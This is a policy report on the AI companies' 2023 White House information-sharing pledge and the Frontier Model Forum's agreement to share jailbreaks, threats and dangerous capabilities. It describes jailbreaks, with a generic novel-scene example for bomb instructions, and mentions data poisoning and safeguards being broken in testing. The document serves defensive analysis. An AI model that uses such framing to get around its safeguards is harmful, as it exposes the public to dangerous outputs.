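# Information sharing on AI risks under the 2023 White House commitments

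## What the companies promised in July 2023

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight promises about safety, security and public trust that sixteen companies made to the administration of US President Joe Biden in 2023 and 2024. In the second, the information-sharing pledge, the companies promised to work toward telling one another and governments about risks they find, dangerous capabilities they discover in their models, and attempts to get around safeguards. The pledge matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, because only a handful of companies build them and much of the knowledge about their dangers starts out inside those companies.

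In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later seven companies signed the voluntary commitments. The White House announced a second group of signatories in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple's later signing in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

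| Date | Companies that signed |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 12 September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple |

The first seven companies mattered most. Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems.

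Nothing compels the companies to keep these promises, and a company that ignores them risks some embarrassment but no penalty. Four days after the first signing, lawyers concluded in WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the commitments were often broadly worded and had no enforcement mechanism. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, noted for the Associated Press that nobody had specified who would hold the companies accountable. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House had still created no way to monitor what companies did or to tell the public about it. The administration acknowledged the lack of enforcement at the time, presenting the commitments as a first step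 and saying that new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

### The wording, clause by clause

The July text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The second commitment consists of a heading and four sentences, and the companies promise much more in some than in others.

In the heading, companies agree to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on three subjects. A company can keep this promise by making an effort, even if no sharing results, and there is no deadline. The heading does not mention civil society or academia.

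In the first sentence, companies "recognize the importance" of information sharing, common standards and best practices. No action follows from recognising something.

The second sentence holds the one firm duty. Companies "commit to establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they can develop and adopt shared safety standards and best practices. The example given is the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is easy to miss that this sentence is about standards. A forum whose members wrote guidelines together and never exchanged a single finding about a single model would fit the description. (Four of the signatories launched such a body the same month, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit.)

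Under the third sentence of the commitment, the forum "can facilitate the sharing of information" on "advances in frontier capabilities" and on emerging risks and threats, such as attempts to circumvent safeguards. It can also facilitate technical working groups. This is broader than the commitment's heading because it covers advances in general, not only dangerous ones. It is surprising for competitors to offer each other such information, which probably helps explain why the drafters went no further than "can".

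Finally, the companies "will engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate". The word "will" is firm, but promising to engage with someone is weaker than promising to inform them, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide when to engage.

The eight companies that signed in September agreed to a slightly looser version. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the sentence about what the forum can do begins with a new condition, "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". The reference to law changes little, because the July commitments were already supposed to be consistent with existing law. The reference to contracts changes more, because companies write their own. A company often discovers an attack on its safeguards in a customer's conversations with the model, and it may have promised that customer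 confidentiality, as companies commonly do. Anthropic, which signed the July text, treats customer content as confidential under its terms of service.

### Two readings of one promise

The White House also issued a fact sheet on the day of the first signing. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds a full copy under the title *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The second commitment is much stronger in this version. The companies "commit to sharing information" about managing AI risks with the rest of the industry, governments, academia and civil society. The fact sheet omits the qualifiers "work toward", "can" and "as appropriate". The White House used the same sentence again in September, although the underlying text had become weaker by then.

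For example, a company might discover a way to make its own model explain how to produce a nerve agent.

Under the detailed text, a company's only definite obligation is to belong to a forum that works on safety standards. It can decide whether to tell the other members what it found, and when to talk to officials and academics. Wang and colleagues credited all sixteen signatories with clearing this low bar because they belonged to a consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, although it was unclear whether any information on risks passed through that consortium.

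Membership is very little evidence that a company kept the promise in the fact sheet. Judging that would require knowing what the company told its rivals and the government about the nerve-agent problem, and whether it gave outside researchers and public-interest groups anything they could use. A company that informed only other developers would have kept its promise to one of these four groups.

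The fact sheet is weaker in some respects. Its sentence on sharing covers best practices, attempts to circumvent safeguards, and technical collaboration, but doesn't mention dangerous capabilities, which are in the heading of the detailed text. "Managing AI risks" is also vague enough that a company might claim to satisfy much of it by publishing a guide to good practice. Neither document sets a threshold for what is serious enough to share, or a deadline for sharing it.

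Careful readers have interpreted the commitment differently. Lawyers at WilmerHale summarised it as an agreement to share standards and best practices, which is close to the narrow reading. Wang and colleagues split it into four tests, three of which concern actual sharing: whether a company shares information with other companies, whether it shares information with government, whether it belongs to a forum, and whether that forum shares information on risks.

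The detailed text is a better guide than the fact sheet to what the companies committed to do, because it is the list of commitments itself and includes terms on scope and duration. The fact sheet is the government's summary for the public, useful as a record of what the White House told everyone else to expect. The heading still matters somewhat, because a company that joined a forum and shared nothing through it for years would have kept the firm duty but could hardly claim to have worked toward sharing.

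### The three subjects

"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's name for dealing with abuse of a product, such as fraud, harassment or child exploitation. A company that catches a criminal group using its chatbot to write thousands of scam messages has found a trust and safety risk. Other companies would want to hear about it, because the group will probably open accounts with one of them as soon as it loses its current ones.

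An emergent capability is one that appears as models grow, without the developers having aimed for it. An example of a dangerous or emergent capability would be an unreleased model breaking into a well-defended computer network without help during testing. Caleb Withers, commenting for CNAS in 2023, pointed out that there was no straightforward way to find the full extent of a model's dangerous capabilities. Other people's test results are therefore valuable, because they may reveal capabilities a company had not thought to look for.

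The most familiar attempt to circumvent safeguards is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what its safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions might comply when the user asks for a scene in a novel where a character explains the recipe. Other methods include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data.

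### Why a company would share, and why it might not

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Shayne Longpre, the lead author of a proposal by more than 30 AI researchers, complains that people report some jailbreaks to only one company even though many might be vulnerable, and keep other flaws secret out of fear. Jailbreaks are not rare. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one research effort found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in two of four frontier models. The researchers had only combined simple, public techniques, and an attacker could try the same combinations on any company's model.

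Disclosure benefits the whole industry, but the burden falls on the company that found the flaw. Its staff have to confirm the flaw and write it up, and the company has to admit that its product was flawed and give competitors the fix for free. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum's members are AI companies that would like legal protection, so it has an interest in stressing this. But the fear has some basis. AI Frontiers reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that was useful for cyberattacks. Another company with a similar flaw might well hesitate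 to disclose it.

Suppose five companies each find one jailbreak a month, and each jailbreak works on all five companies' models. If everyone shares, each company gives one warning and gets four back, which is worthwhile even if giving a warning is fairly burdensome. But a company that keeps quiet while the others share still gets its four warnings and avoids the burden. Every company has this same incentive, and if they all act on it, each knows only about the jailbreak it found, and all five are worse off than if they had shared.

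Sharing information on AI risks has an ordinary free-rider problem, because a company can benefit from what others disclose without disclosing anything itself. Companies can reduce this by sharing only with those that also contribute, dealing with each other repeatedly so that they notice who stays silent, and agreeing on confidentiality so that disclosure does them less harm. A public promise to the White House adds some pressure, but not much when outsiders cannot see which companies are withholding information.

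It also helps to begin with information that companies lose little by sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, from March 2025, describes early briefings built on publications by the Forum's members. Anthropic had published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and OpenAI had published reports on threats, and the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Neither company gave up much, since both were publishing anyway. Information about dangerous capabilities is harder to share, because a company that warns its rivals about what an unreleased model can do also reveals how good the model is.

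### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, though people often use "information sharing" for any case in which a company tells someone about a problem. The Forum's distinction is useful for judging the pledge.

In the earlier example, a company's model explained how to produce a nerve agent. If the model were on public release and a user got that explanation through a jailbreak, the company's engineers would block the jailbreak, search their records for other people who used it, and repair the safeguard. This is incident response, which happens under time pressure and mostly inside the company. If a law defines such an event as reportable, the company must also notify a designated authority within a set time, which is incident reporting. Information sharing is describing the jailbreak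 to other developers so that they can test their own models. The company could do this even if no user had ever tried the jailbreak, and it might later receive similar warnings from other developers.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
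| Direction | Many-way | One-way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

Sharing is usually voluntary and reporting is usually a legal duty, although a company can also report voluntarily. The information-sharing pledge concerns sharing, so a company does not keep it just by filing every report the law requires, or by having a fast and competent response team whose lessons stay inside the company.

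The Frontier Model Forum also draws a more disputable policy conclusion from the distinction. It argues that near misses and minor incidents generally belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting duties would overwhelm authorities with trivial notices and make companies wary of sharing early warnings. This is plausible, but it is also convenient for the companies, since a regulator may never hear about a near miss shared only through a voluntary channel. How much this matters depends on who is in the channel. The Forum defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, the same four groups as in the White House fact sheet, but it began its own exchange with member companies alone.

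### Which models, and for how long

Where the July commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model released at the time. In the September text, these commitments covered only models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The companies intended the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

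Fist objected in his notes for CNAS that the July scope excluded systems no more capable than GPT-4, and apparently specialised systems too. This gap is less serious for the information-sharing pledge, the second commitment, because it mentions no particular model and jailbreaks of older models are also attempts to circumvent safeguards.

It is less clear how long the commitments last. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had built on them, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody rescinded the commitments themselves. Anthropic (2024) listed them that November among eight sets of voluntary commitments it was working to meet. By March 2025 they had disappeared from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, responded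 that the company still intended to honour them. The White House gave nobody the job of deciding when a new regulation covers "substantially the same issues". If the Forum's distinctions are right, a law that only makes companies report incidents to an authority covers a different issue, so the information-sharing pledge would stay in effect after such a law passed.

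## Setting up a forum: the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they and three other companies became the first to sign the White House commitments. This met the only firm requirement in the information-sharing pledge, which was to establish or join a forum for work on safety standards. They took another 20 months to sign an agreement on sharing their findings with each other.

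### The launch and the pledge

The four founders issued a joint announcement, and Google's *Frontier Model Forum* is one copy of it. Some of its wording is close to the pledge's. It lists "facilitating information sharing among companies and governments" as one of the Forum's three areas of work for its first year, and everything after "facilitating" is also in the pledge's heading. Both documents also use the phrase "trust and safety risks".

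The announcement commits more firmly to sharing than the pledge does. Under the pledge, a forum "can facilitate" sharing. In the announcement, the founders said the Forum would "establish trusted, secure mechanisms" for it and follow the cybersecurity practice of responsible disclosure. Under that practice, someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately and leaves time for a repair before publishing. But the announcement is vaguer about what to share. The pledge specifies dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards, while the founders wrote only of information "regarding AI safety and risks".

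The founders did not say that the pledge led them to create the Forum. Their announcement credits the US government, along with several other governments and international bodies, with important contributions to AI guardrails in general, but does not mention the commitments the founders had made the week before. AIwire's *Frontier Model Forum*, a trade press report from the time, links the two events only by reporting that the Forum came after the pledge.

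The four rival companies were probably planning the Forum while they negotiated the pledge, since they could hardly have agreed on a new organisation's objectives and membership rules in five days. The White House talks may have prompted the plan, or the companies may already have had it, and the drafters wrote a duty that the companies were about to fulfil anyway. The public record fits both explanations. If the second is right, the pledge's firmest clause changed very little for the four founders and mattered mainly for the other signatories, who still had to find a forum.

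The Forum has since described the promise of trusted, secure mechanisms as its founding mandate. The companies set this mandate for themselves, since the words come from the founders' own announcement. The original passage was about sharing among "companies, governments and relevant stakeholders", but the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a broader mandate for a mechanism between industry, civil society and government, which is harder to deliver.

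### Twenty months to an agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page gives a date for each step.

| Date | Step | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launch the Forum | 0 |
| 25 October 2023 | The founders announce an executive director, Chris Meserole | 3 |
| 8 February 2024 | The Forum joins the US AI Safety Institute's consortium | 6 |
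| 20 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the Forum | 10 |
| 28 March 2025 | The Forum announces that all six members have signed an information-sharing agreement | 20 |

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", the Forum's term for abilities that could cause large-scale harm. When it announced the signing, the Forum said it had spent the past year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define the scope of the sharing and establish legal protections, which means the work began in about March 2024, eight months after the launch.

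The Forum has not said publicly which legal questions took longest. Competitors that share information about their products have to consider antitrust law and protect their own secrets. Meserole told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what security information companies can exchange under antitrust and export control law. He was still asking for that guidance more than a year after the Forum's members had signed, so legal uncertainty was probably an obstacle, but it is not known how many of the 20 months it accounts for.

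In an August 2024 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum described five workstreams, on biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI models, safety evaluations and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. It had also helped set up a research fund and taken part in two international summits. The update does not mention an agreement between the companies, although the Forum later said lawyers were already working on one. It uses the term "information-sharing" to mean telling the public and policymakers about the Forum's own work.

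The members appear to have shared some information before March 2025. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Frontier Model Forum called information-sharing central to its operations and said that members shared lessons learned. By August 2024, the companies' biosafety and cyber specialists were meeting in standing groups. Such groups need little legal preparation to discuss how to test whether a model understands a laboratory protocol. Companies need more before giving a competitor a jailbreak that still works or describing what an unreleased model can do, and the pledge's heading is about this more sensitive information.

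### Who runs it and who pays

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers trade associations and chambers of commerce. Such organizations exist to advance their members' common interests, whereas charities must serve the public. US law allows the Forum to lobby, but it has chosen not to. The Forum's *Our mission* describes its work as providing public benefits related to AI safety and security.

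Membership fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure averages $500,000 for each of the six members, which is very little for companies of this size. Programmes accounted for between 55% and 61% of spending in the two years, and administration for most of the rest. This budget has to cover all three of the Forum's mandates, which are best practices, research and information sharing.

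The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors provided $12 million for a separate AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test on practical problems in virology, which developers, regulators and academics can use to check whether a model would help someone do dangerous laboratory work. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which AI companies control, took over managing the grants.

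An operating board oversees Meserole, and each member company has one seat. The annual report lists six board members, most of whom work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. That is normal for a trade association, but it means that most of the people in charge of the exchange are not the engineers who find and fix jailbreaks, though the Forum convenes those engineers in its working groups.

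Nobody on the Forum's operating board represents the public, a government or a university. At the launch, the founders promised to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design within weeks, and to set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. The annual report, which covers the two years after the launch, lists the operating board but no advisory board.

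### Who can join

In July 2023 the Forum was open to organisations that "develop and deploy frontier models", which the founders defined as models exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Taken literally, this definition excluded every company, including the four founders, because a deployed model already exists and so cannot be more capable than every existing model.

The current definition is more workable. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A company applying in December 2026 would therefore have to beat the best of what was widely available in December 2025. It could trail the leaders by most of a year and still get in. The Forum says it made the definition broad on purpose, to include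 more companies that could contribute. (By this standard, a model at the frontier when the Forum launched could easily have dropped behind it before the members had an agreement to share anything.)

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page sets out the remaining criteria:

- A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them.
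- It must have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's release.
- It must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
- It must take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and fund its safety work for at least three years.

These criteria are more demanding than the "strong commitment" to safety that the founders originally asked for. They would keep out a company that denies there is any serious risk, which probably makes members more willing to trust each other. But no criterion requires members to share any findings. The March 2025 agreement is also voluntary, so a company could pay its fees and attend every workshop without sharing its discoveries.

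As of late 2026, the Frontier Model Forum appears to have the same six members as in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole named all six in his June 2026 testimony. The Forum's more recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, includes supportive statements from executives at five of the companies but none from Meta. That is weak evidence that Meta has left, and the Forum has announced no departure.

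### The signatories left outside

Six of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments belong to the Forum. The other ten are Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, mainly sell software that uses AI and might never have met the capability test. Cohere's absence is more notable because it develops its own general-purpose language models. It is unclear whether any of the ten has applied.

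The companies could also meet this commitment through the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST announced in February 2024 as part of its response to Biden's executive order of the previous October. In the consortium, companies, civil society groups and other AI experts were to develop methods and standards for measuring the safety of AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum joined too, and in *FMF Joins USAISI Consortium as a Founding Member* it called processes that include many kinds of participant "vital" for trustworthy AI.

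The consortium fits the pledge's firm duty fairly well. In one respect it fits better than the Forum, because the pledge also promises close engagement with governments, civil society and academia, all of which could join the consortium. But it was much less suited than the Forum to warning competitors about a live jailbreak.

### A small club or a public body

The main advantage of a small group is that secrets are safer in it. Suppose each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking something that another member disclosed in confidence, and that leaks are independent. A group of six then has about an 11% chance of at least one leak in a year. For a group of sixteen, the number of signatories, the chance is about 28%, and for a group of a hundred it is about 87%. The 2% is invented, but the risk rises steeply with size for any plausible figure, and a company would reasonably consider this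 before describing a weakness it had not yet fixed. A company that never contributes is also much easier to notice in a group of six than in a group of a hundred.

Speed is a more doubtful advantage. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, because "building on trusted relationships" would be faster than creating new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in that advice. His organisation's history supports his point that starting from nothing is slow, but it also shows that four to six companies can take 20 months to agree on terms. NIST announced its consortium within about three months of the executive order, partly because members were agreeing to work on measurement and didn't have to share anything sensitive.

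The Forum's small membership also leaves gaps. If all six members fix a jailbreak that they share, it may still work on a model from Cohere or Stability AI. How much this matters depends on what the other models can do, since a jailbroken model that can provide little information about nerve agents is not much help to someone planning to use them. A small group could therefore address most of the catastrophic risk without most of the industry, if it included nearly every company with a highly capable model. This works far less well for fraud and harassment, which don't require the most capable models. The Forum concentrates on biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, so much of what the pledge calls trust and safety risk is outside its focus.

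The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 announced plans to try sharing information with companies that are not members, starting with other frontier developers. In testimony four months later, Meserole said that all the Forum's members had joined the agreement, but did not mention any participants from outside.

Finally, the Forum depends on its members, who fund it, supply its board and choose what to share. A government that convenes a similar body can set the agenda and invite the companies' critics. But companies may say less with officials in the room, and a change of government could affect the body's work. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, less than two years after the institute was created.

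On balance, the Forum seems better suited to sharing sensitive findings, while the public consortium seems better for work on standards. A company could meet the pledge's firm duty through either. But the ten companies that belonged only to the consortium had no regular access to what the Forum's members were learning about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities.

### Self-regulation and its critics

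On the day of the launch, the Fortune article *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) described the Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby", a trade organisation through which companies would try to shape the rules for their own technology.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and in August 2024 it stated that its goal was "to inform and educate, not to lobby". Meserole told the House subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures, because the public and policymakers needed credible channels for information about AI. In the same testimony he recommended that policymakers build on existing channels, clarify antitrust law for the industry and explain when information that companies volunteer to agencies might become public. These recommendations are policy advice, though they may not be lobbying in the legal sense, and the Forum's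 members would be pleased if Congress followed them. The policy still has value, because a company-funded body that campaigned against particular bills would be less credible when it described the risks of its members' products.

The broader objection is that the companies are supervising themselves, even though the Forum stays out of lobbying. The Forum cannot compel members to disclose anything, and outsiders have to rely on its own statements that sharing takes place. Self-organisation is less of a problem for sharing than it would be for safety testing, because the companies hold most of the information and have to be persuaded to share it, but the lack of outside checking is a problem for both.

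Three of the Forum's founders are now planning a second industry body with a larger role. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led organisation, but they disagreed about the government's role. By mid-September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on a standards body with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The planned body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

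The companies first wanted federal oversight for the new body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The three companies then decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's standards would cover pre-release tests of models, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has yet explained what the body could do to a company that broke them.

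Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American labs that September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so he has a commercial reason to complain. But Cohere also signed the White House commitments and is not in the Forum, so he has firsthand experience of larger rivals setting up the institutions.

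A person who had worked with the Forum also had doubts, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. This person thought that such organisations don't necessarily solve the problems of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create new ones in response to public worry. This is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the Forum's early history, in which the companies took five days to announce an organisation and 20 months to agree on how to share sensitive information through it.

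## What member companies may share and how they may use it

The agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025 has two main rules. Companies may share only three categories of information through it: vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. A company that receives the information may use it only for certain purposes related to safety and security, called covered uses. No company has to share anything. The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders know these rules only from the Forum's summaries, the most detailed of which is its May 2026 brief.

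### The three categories

Vulnerabilities are flaws that may compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as susceptibility to jailbreaks or data poisoning. Members can exchange "information and artifacts" about them, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. So a company can presumably share the text of a working jailbreak as well as a description of it.

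Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. A company can tell the others who the attackers might be and how they operate. It can also pass on technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would help another company recognise the same attackers.

The Forum's examples of capabilities of concern are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy (the ability to act without human direction).

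The categories are narrower than the information-sharing pledge because they leave out ordinary fraud. If a criminal group used a jailbreak to generate scam messages, the jailbreak might qualify even though the fraud would not. The information must also concern something unique to frontier AI, so a flaw in a company's ordinary office software would not count.

The pledge also mentions sharing "advances in frontier capabilities" in general. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement of the agreement mentions "capability advances" in its first sentence, but its list of categories includes only capabilities of concern.

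### The nine covered uses

The Forum lists the covered uses without grouping them, but they fall roughly into three groups: defending against attackers, building and testing models, and research and internal rules.

| Group | Covered use | What a recipient may do with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Defending against attackers | Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build up knowledge of attackers |
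| | Monitoring and detection systems | Detect unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse |
| | Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix security gaps in its own systems |
| | Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Building and testing models | Safe development of models | Change safety-specific development practices, for example by generating training data to close a known safety gap |
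| | Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack |
| | Model evaluations | Design tests that identify and reduce safety and security risks |
| Research and internal rules | Safety research | Advance research that promotes responsible development and enables independent evaluations |
| | Safety guidance development | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures on AI safety and security |

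Most of the Forum's nine descriptions include an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The description of safety research has none and is probably the loosest. Research on getting models to reliably follow instructions makes them safer, but also more useful to paying customers.

These limits depend more on how a company uses the information than on what the information is. If one member sends another a record of its model planning a cyberattack, including all of the model's reasoning, the recipient may use the record to train its own model to refuse such requests, but not to make that model a better programmer. Both uses involve training on the same text, so an outsider would have trouble telling which one had happened, and even the company would need good internal controls to be sure.

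### One jailbreak, step by step

Suppose a tester at one member company finds a way of phrasing requests that gets the company's model to help break into computer networks, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. The method also works on models from two other members.

The jailbreak clearly qualifies as a vulnerability, because jailbreaks are the Forum's first example of one and advanced cyberattacks are among the risks the agreement is meant to manage. A jailbreak that only made models swear would be a much weaker candidate, though the Forum has not published a threshold for how serious a flaw must be.

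The tester's notes might also describe how well the model attacked networks once it stopped refusing. That is information about a capability of concern, and the company could share it along with the jailbreak or share only the jailbreak.

Next, the company has to decide whether and when to share the jailbreak. The Forum has mentioned no deadline. The company might prefer to fix its own model first, which would leave the other two exposed in the meantime.

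If the company shares through the Forum, the information can go only to the other five members, not to the government or a vulnerable developer outside the Forum. The Forum has not said whether a company can choose which members receive it. The company might want to leave out three of them, which have no exposed model as far as it knows and would mainly be learning about a competitor's weakness. The company could presumably still warn the government or the outside developer directly, since the covered uses restrict what recipients do. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including to CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum says it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, so a company with a legal duty to report the jailbreak would have to do that separately.

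A company that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own models, search its records for users who have already tried it, and build a filter that blocks it. Its engineers can generate hundreds of variations, train the model to refuse them all, and add some of them to the tests that future models have to pass. They can also study why the same method works on different companies' models.

The Forum says recipients may use information only within the listed categories, though it has not published a list of forbidden uses. The rule would bar a recipient from telling customers that a competitor's model is easy to jailbreak, or from using the warning to guess when the competitor's next model will be ready and moving a release date to beat it. It would also bar the recipient from using the jailbreak to get restricted answers out of the finder's model and train on them.

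Side benefits are harder to classify. After studying the jailbreak, a company might replace a crude filter with a more precise one, and its model might then refuse fewer legitimate questions, which customers would like. This is probably allowed, because the purpose was to improve a safeguard. It would be less clear whether this was allowed if product managers had requested the same work because refusals were reducing sales.

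### What members have exchanged

The exchange began with briefings on jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's threat reports. In its December 2025 annual report, the Frontier Model Forum described the agreement and the sharing mechanism but did not report that anything had been shared through it.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update was the first to say that members had "successfully shared the covered information" and to give examples, which ranged from security vulnerabilities and "jailbreak repositories" to improved safety protocols. A collection of jailbreaks is much more useful to an engineer than a briefing on a published paper, because the engineer can run them all against a model and see which ones work.

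None of these examples is a capability of concern. The Forum has given no instance of a company telling its rivals about a dangerous ability it had found in its own model, though the update could be read as covering all three categories. It would not be surprising if no company had done so, because such a warning reveals a lot.

The Forum also used the exchange to produce guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a doctor and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin affects the nervous system. The guidance covers how models should respond to these requests in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum also plans to develop some material that is too sensitive to publish, which it hopes to share with a wider group than its members.

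In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum added that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe any of the improvements.

The public does not know how many items members have exchanged, which companies contributed them, or how long they took to share them. It also does not know whether any company has broken the limits on use, or what would happen to one that did. The Forum's statements are good evidence that some sharing takes place, since six companies would be unlikely to let it claim an exchange that they all knew had not happened. But the statements contain very little information about how much is shared.

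One independent test suggests that the exchange has not brought every member up to the same standard. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four frontier models in July 2026. Those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but FAR.AI broke those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. Google had been party to the agreement for 16 months by then. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already used. The agreement lets a company learn from the others but does not require it to fix anything. Google may well have known about these defences and decided against them, perhaps because stricter safeguards cost money and block some legitimate users.

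### Distillation, where safety and revenue overlap

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation means training on the outputs of a rival's model in violation of the rival's terms of service, often through disguised accounts.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. This fits with the companies' public statements. According to the sources Meserole listed in his testimony, Google and OpenAI published warnings about distillation on 12 February, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. The Forum released its own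 brief on the subject the same day as Anthropic.

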